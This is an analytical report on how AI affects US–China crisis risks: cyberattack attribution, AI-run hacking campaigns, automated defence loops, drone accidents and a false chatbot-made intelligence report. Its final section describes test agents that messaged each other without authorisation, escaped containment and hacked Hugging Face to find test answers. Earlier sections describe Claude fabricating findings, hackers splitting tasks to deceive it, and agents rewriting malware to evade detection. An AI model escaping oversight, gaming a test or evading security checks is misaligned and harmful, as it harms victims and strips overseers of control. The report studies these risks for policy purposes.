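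### False flags and runaway malware

Unlike the teenagers, some later attackers tried to frame someone else. On 8 April 2015, hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted jihadist messages on its social media accounts under the name CyberCaliphate. The *Charlie Hebdo* killings had taken place in Paris three months earlier, so it was easy to believe Islamic State was responsible. By June, French investigators suspected a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence, but France did not formally blame that service until April 2025.

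On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the website and Wi-Fi of the Winter Olympics in South Korea during the opening ceremony. Its makers had copied an identifying mark from North Korean malware, and other fragments resembled the tools of Chinese groups. By 24 February, American intelligence officials had told *The Washington Post* that Russian military hackers were responsible and had tried to make North Korea look guilty. In March, the security company Kaspersky published evidence that the mark was forged, since it did not match the rest of the program. American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in October 2020.

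Malware can also hit victims that its makers did not mean to attack. On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware through a Ukrainian accounting program. Within hours it had spread beyond Ukraine and crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. It also reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion and publicly blamed Moscow in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Moscow had ordered an attack on Ukraine, but it is unlikely to have wanted to hit its own oil company. An American official looking at Merck's frozen computers that afternoon could have correctly suspected Russia and wrongly concluded that it was attacking the United States.

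### Which clues survive

AI weakens some of the usual clues to an attacker's identity much more than others.

| Clue | How AI weakens it | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and code | An AI system can rewrite malware quickly or imitate another group's style | Mistakes in the disguise; reused parts |
| Skill and scale | A few people can run many intrusions at once | Very little |
| Language and working hours | An AI agent writes fluent text in many languages and needs no sleep | The hours at which humans give instructions |
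| Servers and accounts | An AI agent can set up replacements quickly | Payments, registrations and reused servers |
| Targets | Decoy attacks become cheaper | Who would want the stolen material |
| Secret intelligence | Fewer people take part, so there is less talk to intercept | Human sources and intercepted orders |
| AI company records | Stolen accounts point to the wrong owner | Instructions, approvals and their timing |

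An attacker's skill has probably lost the most value as a clue to who they are. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, can observe how hackers misuse them. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, because individuals with AI can now sustain campaigns that recently needed many specialists. The officials who overestimated the teenagers behind Solar Sunrise would find that mistake even harder to avoid today.

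*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account was scored for risk, partly by how much AI could help it do harm. A hacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in risk. The median account used AI for 16 techniques, which five years earlier might have suggested a well-resourced organisation. The study did not test whether investigators could tell states from criminals, so it supports Anthropic's conclusion only indirectly.

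Only 54 of the 832 accounts used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most of the hackers apparently used AI mainly to prepare, which is good news for investigators because anything the hackers did by hand afterwards could still reveal their habits. But the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, partly because more hackers were using AI during live intrusions.

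An AI company's records are a new and potentially very good source of evidence about a cyberattack. They can contain the instructions a hacker gave, which the victim's own logs lack, and show when a person approved the next step. If Chinese hackers use an American model, Washington may be able to get the records quickly, but if American hackers use one, Beijing would have to trust an American company to report on them honestly. If the hackers run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, no AI company has such records.

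### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known use of such records concerns China. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign while banning accounts and notifying victims and authorities, and published its findings in November.

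Anthropic estimated from the pace and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is still much too fast for a person typing. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as breaking in and taking data. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

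The humans also deceived Claude by claiming to be testing defences for legitimate security companies and by splitting the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. An investigator who had only the instructions might conclude that this was an authorised test that had gone wrong. The approvals are better evidence of intent, because they show that a person repeatedly reviewed stolen material and decided what to keep.

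Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence, but published no evidence for the attribution. It described the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, which is weak evidence of state involvement for the reasons its staff gave a few months later. The company may have had better evidence that it kept private, such as account details or information from governments. Security researchers complained that it also left out technical indicators, such as server addresses, that other companies could have used to check its account.

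Other critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the AI's independence, and pointed out that the company had a product to sell. Anthropic admitted that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. One expert told Breaking Defense (2025), a military news site, that these failures suggested people "would be crazy to trust agentic AI" to work without human oversight. This is a fair objection to the idea that the attack was fully autonomous, but the hackers still used Claude to break into several important networks.

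Chinese officials called the accusation unfounded and said that Beijing opposes hacking. As with the denials discussed earlier, an outsider can learn very little from this. Anthropic's records are good evidence that an AI agent did most of the work, but the public has to take the company's word that the Chinese government had a role. Officials in Beijing have no reason to do so, since Anthropic is an American company and has shown them nothing they could check.

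### Russian spies, Chinese students and stolen accounts

The strongest comparable case of 2026 is Russian. In September, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude throughout a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They stole email from drone-component manufacturers, stole the development software for a drone's vision system and targeted at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. AI agents also checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it was no longer detected.

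Code that is rewritten often is a poor clue to who is behind an attack, but the attribution here is more convincing than in the 2025 case. One of the operators spoke Russian, and the targets were of interest to Russian intelligence. More importantly, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that Microsoft had studied the same activity and linked the group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi to part of Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic also published technical indicators this time. Someone posing as Russian intelligence could imitate the language and the choice of targets, but would find it much harder to fool two companies looking at different records.

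An AI agent that can revise malware until security products miss it might also revise a false flag until attribution tools identify the wrong country. This could help attackers avoid mistakes like the mismatch that gave away the makers of the Olympic malware. Anthropic does not report anyone using AI this way, but the Russian group had already automated a similar process.

The same report describes a Chinese-speaking group whose case is more ambiguous and perhaps more relevant to a US–China crisis. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including several governments, and its searches for unknown flaws in security products ran while its members were away from their computers. It also collected public US military material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. Two of its operators were undergraduates in Hunan province, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job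 at a Chinese security company. They may have been contractors, or students building a portfolio for employers. All of their hands-on intrusions were against victims inside China, which does not look like a normal foreign spying operation.

A foreign government that saw only its own logs would probably have suspected the Chinese state because of the scale and Chinese origin of the attacks. Beijing might not have known who the attackers were. The case closely resembles Solar Sunrise in 1998, except that the teenagers behind those intrusions had no AI software that could keep working through the night.

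Records held by AI companies can also mislead investigators. Criminals steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's programs use a paid AI service, and use the customer's account to run attacks. Anthropic points out that this activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. If someone attacked a Chinese power company with a key stolen from an American defence contractor, the records would wrongly support Beijing's suspicion that Washington was behind it. The American government could truthfully say that the contractor was a victim, but Beijing would have reason to doubt an explanation that cleared Washington of blame.

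Such cases become public only if the company looks for them and decides to publish. David Agranovich, a former Russia director at the US National Security Council, made this point about the September report and warned that companies would stop sharing their findings unless they had an incentive or were required to.

### Implants and ordinary failures

A government that has already found foreign hackers in its infrastructure can mistake a simple breakdown for an attack. In May 2023 Microsoft and US agencies reported that a Chinese group, which Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, was inside American infrastructure, including on Guam, a Pacific island with large US bases. In February 2024 the agencies reported that the group had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks, in some cases at least five years earlier. Its targets did not fit ordinary spying, and the agencies concluded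 that it was preparing to disrupt these networks in a crisis or war.

Fifteen days after that warning, on 22 February 2024, AT&T's mobile network failed across the United States for at least twelve hours. The outage blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to emergency services. Federal agencies investigated whether it was a cyberattack. Senator Marco Rubio wrote that he did not know the cause, but that things would be a hundred times worse when China launched a cyberattack before invading Taiwan. That evening AT&T said it had made a mistake while expanding its network.

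The AT&T failure happened in a calm week, and the company found the cause quickly. A similar failure during a blockade of Taiwan would be much more dangerous. Suppose a faulty software update stopped the cranes at a Californian port, and investigators who searched its network then found a Chinese implant. The implant would have had nothing to do with the failure, but few officials would believe this at first, because it had been put there to cause exactly this kind of disruption. Investigators would also struggle to rule it out as the cause. Volt Typhoon tends to use stolen passwords and a network's own management tools, so a lack of malware would prove little.

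In a wargame described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a Chinese team with AI concentrated its attacks on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. A failed software update could plausibly disrupt ports for as long, so officials could not tell from the length of a stoppage whether it was an attack or an accident.

Beijing's denials make this problem worse. In April 2024 a Chinese government cybersecurity centre claimed that Volt Typhoon was really a criminal ransomware group. That October it accused US agencies of planting Chinese text in code to frame other countries. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans present took the acknowledgement as a warning over Taiwan. If Beijing publicly denies implants that Washington has good evidence for, Washington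 will probably also disbelieve a truthful denial about the cranes.

China makes similar accusations. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three alleged employees of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and accused them of hacking the Asian Winter Games. In October, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time, on which banks, power grids and communications depend. China did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to check either accusation. But Chinese officials who believe them would interpret a power grid failure much as Americans would interpret the port incident.

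AI gives both sides another reason to break into each other's networks before a conflict begins. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that states may want to study a rival's machine-learning defences in advance. The rival may find such an intrusion especially threatening, whatever the motive, because it could reveal how to get past those defences. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has already named two American models as risks to Chinese infrastructure, though he did not claim that anyone had used them against China.

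### When one side's defence looks like an attack

In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai warns that two governments could end up fighting without either having decided to attack. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country could read the response as an attack and retaliate before it understood what had happened.

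A criminal could start a loop in which American and Chinese defensive systems keep responding to each other. Suppose he uses a hijacked server in China to probe an American military network. An American defensive system traces the probe and disables the server, which also runs part of a Chinese hospital's network. A Chinese defensive system detects interference from an American military address and disables the American machine behind it. The American system now has evidence of a Chinese attack. Each government's records are accurate, but they show the other country intruding first.

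Whether such an exchange would die out depends on *k*, how disruptive each response is compared with the act that provoked it. After *n* responses, the disruption is *kⁿ* times the original. Thirty responses would reduce it to about a thousandth if *k* is 0.8, but multiply it by about 237 if *k* is 1.2. With two minutes between responses, this would take an hour, while Beijing may take 48 hours to answer a call. Real systems would not follow such a regular pattern, but small differences in how strongly they respond could matter a lot when humans have no time to step in.

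The loop requires a defensive system to act outside its own network. Most automated defence only blocks traffic or disconnects an infected computer, so the other side sees just a failed connection, and *k* in the formula is close to zero. The danger begins when a government lets its systems disable foreign machines without human approval. No such case between the United States and China is publicly known. Past cyberattacks have rarely led to military retaliation, but humans usually had time to choose the response.

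Both governments have nevertheless shown interest in this kind of automation. The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy, quoted in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, promises to adopt AI agents for "network defense and disruption". Combining defense and disruption could remove the gap that safety depends on. Chen has written that cybersecurity is entering a phase of "fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI".

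Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. This would help where a mistake could do the most damage. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that automated attacks on nuclear command should be near the top of any discussion between nuclear states. But Sisson's rule might not stop an exchange of cyberattacks from starting, because a defensive system may not detect that an ordinary-looking server supports a hospital or a military network.

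### Can AI find the culprit faster?

AI also helps investigators. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign, and an AI system can read far more logs in an hour than a team of people. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several of defenders' existing advantages, including their ability to observe their own networks and the time attacks take. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that AI will help attackers in the short term but defenders in the long term, as the advantage in detection moves towards them.

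Faster log analysis can help investigators find intruders, but it does little to shorten the time governments spend checking secret sources, consulting allies and deciding what to reveal. An attacker with the same AI tools can also remove the clues that investigators' software is best at finding.

Faster forensics may be most valuable when there was no attack. If an AI system could show within half an hour that a bad update had stopped the port's cranes, US officials would not have to rely on China's denial. The evidence would be on the port's own computers, and an innocent operator would have good reason to share it. Investigators would still have to check the result by hand, because AI systems can fabricate findings, as Claude sometimes did for the hackers who used it in 2025. A similar system could fabricate a link to China in the first hour of a crisis, when officials would be most inclined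 to believe it.

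## Accidents with unmanned weapons and errors in machine-made intelligence

Machines can also cause a clash between two militaries at sea or in the air. An unmanned weapon may do something its commanders did not intend, such as firing at an aircraft or crossing a border. An intelligence tool may report an action the rival never took, and commanders may then deliberately respond to it. After an accident, a government usually learns that it has something to explain. Officials who believe a false report see no reason to call the rival and check, because they think they already know what happened.

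### What the two militaries now field

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly with China in mind, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. In December 2025 the US military said it had based its first squadron of LUCAS attack drones, modelled on an Iranian design, in the Middle East. Larger Reaper and Triton surveillance drones already fly from Okinawa, within reach of Taiwan. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force. The strategy covers everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

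China showed large underwater drones and unmanned combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Two months later it began sea trials of the *Sichuan*, an amphibious ship with a catapult that can launch drones. Observers cannot tell from a parade how many of these weapons work, but Chinese drones already fly around Taiwan regularly. In January 2026 Taiwan said that a Chinese drone had flown for several minutes over Pratas, an island Taiwan holds in the South China Sea. The PLA called the flight normal training.

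Few weapons choose their own targets. A human pilot flies a Reaper drone by satellite link, and most cheap attack drones follow a preloaded route. Air-defence systems, however, have been able to choose their own targets for decades, because a crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile.

### Friendly aircraft and phantom missiles

The Patriot air-defence system can detect, classify and engage targets automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so its operators could not see the wider air picture. They had about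 a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

Shortly afterwards, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar after being warned that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy F/A-18 pilot after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also pointed to the heavy friendly air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq carried out nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 5,000 as a missile, it would have produced about eight false alarms, nearly as many as the real attacks.

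An even larger share of alarms would be false around Taiwan in peacetime, because practically every aircraft that a ship's radar detects there is harmless. Captains have the most reason to switch their ships' defences to automatic when they fear an attack, so crews may give up their chance to catch a mistake when it would be most dangerous.

### Lost links, wrong routes and colliding boats

Designers program most drones to do something safe, such as circle or fly home, if they lose contact with their operators. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost contact in Maryland and flew into restricted airspace near Washington because a software fault kept it from turning back. A drone that did the same off the Chinese coast could look like an intruder ignoring warnings. If Chinese jamming caused the loss of contact, Washington would see a Chinese attack on its drone, while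 Beijing would see an American incursion. If a drone stopped instead, the other side might collect it, as a Chinese crew did with an American underwater drone in 2016.

Navigation faults can send a drone much further. On 10 March 2022 a Soviet-made Tu-141 drone flew out of the war in Ukraine, crossed Romania and Hungary and crashed in Zagreb, Croatia. All three countries belong to NATO. Russia and Ukraine both denied that the drone was theirs. Croatia could not tell from the wreck alone who had launched it, because Russia and Ukraine had both inherited the type.

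When about twenty Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk rejected the suggestion that it was a mistake, while Trump said it could have been one. Belarus said jamming had knocked some drones off course and that it had warned Poland as they approached. Poland's top general confirmed the warning and called it helpful. The warning came from a Russian ally on bad terms with Warsaw and could not settle whether Moscow had sent the drones deliberately, but the Polish military could still use the approximate course and timing it gave.

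Taiwan's Kinmen islands lie only a few kilometres from the Chinese city of Xiamen, so a much smaller navigation error could carry a drone across the line there. A warning like the one from Belarus would have to arrive within minutes.

Unmanned boats can also collide by accident. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a software fault had stopped an unmanned boat during a US Navy test off California, and that a second one then hit it and vaulted over its deck. Both were American. Boats from rival navies would have no shared control system, and each might steer in a way that the other's software was not designed to handle. Two boats approaching head-on at 30 knots each would close a one-kilometre gap in about 32 seconds. A telephone call could not prevent a collision in that time, but rules agreed beforehand might. The 2014 memorandum on encounters covers what crews should do, but an unmanned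 boat has nobody aboard to answer the radio.

### The Reaper collision over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea. The US military said the fighters harassed it for over half an hour and dumped fuel on it before one struck its propeller. The operators had to bring the drone down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had manoeuvred sharply and lost control.

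Lloyd Austin and the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, spoke by telephone the day after the collision, for the first time since October. General Mark Milley also spoke to his Russian counterpart. The two governments held these conversations even though relations between them were terrible. Six weeks earlier, Beijing had refused Austin's call about the balloon.

The calls did not produce an agreed account. On 16 March the Pentagon released video from the drone that showed a fighter approaching and releasing fuel. This was much better evidence than another denial, because Moscow could not easily explain it away, but it lacked the most important moment. The picture cut out at impact and returned with a damaged propeller in view.

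Russia's story would have been more believable if software had been flying the Reaper. People expect software to do odd things, and a pilot who caused a crash could blame the software. To rebut that, Washington would have needed to disclose how the drone made decisions, which it would be reluctant to reveal to any rival.

An earlier incident suggests that a false explanation can sometimes ease tensions. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a manned British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea. Eleven days later Russian defence minister Sergei Shoigu told London that the cause was a technical malfunction, and Britain publicly said it did not consider the incident a deliberate escalation. The BBC reported a year later, citing Western defence sources, that the pilot had misunderstood an order and believed he had permission to fire. Blaming a malfunction was convenient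 for both governments, and it will be at least as convenient when AI is involved. A government that blames a software fault will therefore need logs or video to support its account if the other side has any reason to doubt it.

Nobody died in the Reaper collision, which probably made restraint easier. After Iran shot down a large American drone in June 2019, Trump said he found it hard to believe that it was intentional. He then called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Wargame experiments also suggest that restraint is easier when the loss is a drone. But an unmanned boat that rammed a crewed Chinese coastguard ship could kill people, and Beijing would have little reason to care that nobody was aboard the boat.

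A permanent hotline between theatre commanders would suit these accidents best. But an officer whose drone has stopped responding also has to admit the loss of control before anyone asks, and would need permission in advance to do so.

### How the US nearly boarded a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

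The report began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The underlying information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

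The military prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found out how the analyst had produced it and called off the boarding. CNN had four anonymous sources, but not all of them supported every detail. The passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) show how many supported the most alarming ones.

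| Detail | CNN's sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

The evidence for a planned interception is therefore fairly strong. The claim that it almost started a war is one person's judgement about something that did not happen. Boarding a merchant ship would have been a serious act against China, but the two governments would still have had several chances to avoid a war.

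The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request for comment either. Beijing does not appear to have made any official statement. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the state-owned *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, called for mechanisms to keep technical failures from becoming security crises, and said these would not require either country to share its military models. This was a mild response to a plan to put armed Americans on a Chinese ship, perhaps because Xi arrived in Washington for his state visit three days later and Beijing did not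 want to spoil the summit.

CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Nobody has publicly named the ship. Global Times' *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026) says the false report described the cargo as bound for Iran, but the Straits Times account says CNN did not specify a destination. It is also unclear who approved the operation, why anyone rechecked the intelligence, and whether Beijing knew about the incident in the spring.

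Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations by inspectors general, the officials who examine misconduct inside US agencies. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) reports that their letter refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. The senators were right to include "potential", because the only public evidence still comes from CNN's sources.

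### Why the report was believed

People who work with a generally reliable machine tend to stop checking it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students watched instruments in a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to point out a problem, the students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65% followed it, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

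Chatbots may strengthen this habit because they explain their answers fluently. Defense One, a military news site, described two 2026 studies in March. Researchers at the Wharton business school found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and sometimes defer to an answer they know is wrong. A Princeton paper found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives people false confidence. Neither finding proves that the analyst behaved this way, but both help explain how a trained person could pass on such a claim.

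Automation bias explains the analyst's mistake better than the commanders', because the commanders may not have known that a machine was involved until the review. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew the warning came from a new and unreliable system and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he reported a false alarm. By contrast, the officers who received the report about the ship saw a familiar format that normally meant a human had weighed the evidence. The analyst had used AI to write up the AI's own finding, which removed the clue that might have prompted the officers to doubt it.

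If the chatbot merely misread a line in the manifest and then found other material that fit the misreading, the mix of open sources and signals intelligence may also have led readers to count one clue twice.

Such mistakes are likely even with a good tool when the cargo being sought is rare. Suppose one ship in a thousand carries weapons components, and a chatbot recognises every such cargo but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 ships, it would flag the one carrying components and about ten others, so only about 9% of flagged ships would be carrying them. These numbers are invented, and the proportion of ships carrying components may have been higher in the Iran war. But a commander who hears only that a 99% accurate system has flagged a ship could easily think it was almost certainly carrying weapons components.

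Chinese internet users quoted by the Global Times article accused the US military of blaming AI for its own bad intelligence work. The article recalls two failures that did not involve a chatbot: the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and the 1998 bombing of the al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan. People also make mistakes when their machines give them correct information. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer had recorded the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

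There is a similar dispute over the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which the senators also asked inspectors to examine. Their letter cites reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error. The two explanations can both be true, because people have to keep the data up to date and check the platform's output.

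AI can make this checking harder by giving people more to check. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that the US military used AI more in the Iran war than in any earlier conflict, and that AI sifted data for possible targets far faster than people could. The number of people able to check those targets had not grown to match. Jack Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, but he described targeting as a dying career field. He could barely find people for the jobs as early as 2017, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

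Humans made every decision about the Chinese ship, so a promise to keep humans involved would not have prevented the mistake. A label on the report saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prevented it, or a rule that someone had to read the original manifest before aircraft took off. Schuler notes that US agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for checking the systems' output.

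### Could a call have stopped the boarding?

In July 1993 American officials told Beijing that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was bound for Iran with chemicals for making poison gas. Beijing investigated and denied it, and Jiang Zemin gave his personal assurance, but Washington did not believe him. US warships shadowed the *Yinhe* for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port, with American experts present, found none of the chemicals. Washington declined to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on its intelligence.

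A call to Beijing in 2026 would probably have brought another denial, which officials who trusted the report would probably have discounted. The 1993 inspection settled the matter because it did not depend on anyone's word. Asking Beijing still helped, because it led to a long argument about how to check the cargo instead of a possible seizure.

There was probably time to do something similar in 2026. A merchant ship at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles a day, and the US Navy can follow one without boarding it. Waiting would have been risky if the ship was about to reach port, and a warning could have given a guilty crew time to throw the evidence overboard. But officials could have checked the report without telling China anything, so neither risk was a reason to launch aircraft before checking it.

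A fixed procedure could require officials to ask the other government even when they feel sure. Under a 2004 agreement with Liberia, where many foreign owners register their ships, the United States asks for permission before boarding a suspected vessel and may treat two hours of silence as consent. China has no such agreement with the United States and would be very unlikely to accept silence as consent, since its own hotline protocol allows 48 hours for a reply. It might accept a duty to ask, which would at least require an American officer to present the evidence to someone with a reason to dispute it.

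If the boarding had gone ahead and a sailor had died, the crisis would have been much harder to resolve through a crisis channel. Beijing would have been right to conclude that Washington had ordered the operation. American officials would have had to explain that they ordered it because they believed a chatbot's mistake, which would have sounded much like blaming an outdated map for the bombing of the Belgrade embassy. In the first hours, before discovering the mistake, they would probably have defended the boarding.

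Chinese intelligence could make the same kind of mistake. Recorded Future, a security company, reported in June 2025 that the PLA had probably adapted language models for intelligence work. A Chinese analyst's chatbot might misidentify an American supply flight to Taiwan as a delivery of missiles, and the resulting report would look as official in Beijing as the one about the ship did in Washington. Milley could reassure Li in 2020 because American intelligence had discovered what the Chinese feared, but if Washington had not heard about the false report, it would not know what to deny.

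## AI systems that act without anyone's orders

A rogue AI action is one that neither the system's developer nor its user intended or authorised. It differs from the false report about the Chinese ship, which began when an analyst typed a question into a chatbot, and from hacking with AI, where a person chooses the targets.

The government of the country where the system runs may learn about the act later than the victim does, and it can't stop machines belonging to a company that hasn't noticed the problem either. When the victim's government asks, the host government has to deny ordering anything, and a guilty government would say the same.

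### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents in a closed environment, but some reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test.

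According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving each other unauthorised messages on 12 May and had gained forbidden internet access by 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day.

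Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring software. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole operation, but the company did not know which model was involved. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a frontier lab, a developer of the most advanced AI, because the agent was so sophisticated. He wrote this only after OpenAI had confessed, and the July disclosure names no suspect.

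On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about OpenAI's own network led its staff to the agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and called Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

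Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* summarises a slightly different account from Reuters. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. OpenAI said the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not identify them. The two accounts differ by a few days at most, and in both, OpenAI itself identified its agent as responsible.

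Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July, and Reuters reported that it contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack. It is less clear when OpenAI told the government. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, received a briefing, but gives no date. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment on whether OpenAI had reported the matter.

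The agents had also used other people's accounts. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that one belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. OpenAI counted four such accounts on four services. One account served as a relay and another as storage, so part of the trail led to bystanders. Although both companies reported honestly, The Record noted that their first explanations described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems.

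### Hypothetical: the victim is a Chinese state network

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, predicted that there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. To see what Washington would face, suppose instead the same events at OpenAI, except that the agents looked for the answers to their hacking test in a Chinese government database of software flaws. China has such a database, and it would be a sensible place to look. Researchers have linked the body that runs it to the Ministry of State Security.

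The hours below run from the break-in on 11 July. They are rounded to whole days, because the public record mostly gives dates.

| Hour | What happened in reality | What Beijing would know | What Washington would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agents break in | Probably nothing | Nothing, and OpenAI would not know either |
| 48 | The intrusion ends as the victim responds | A fast and skilful intruder was in a state network | Nothing, unless US intelligence noticed the alarm |
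| 120 | Hugging Face goes public | AI agents did it, and part of the trail leads to American companies | Whatever Beijing chose to say |
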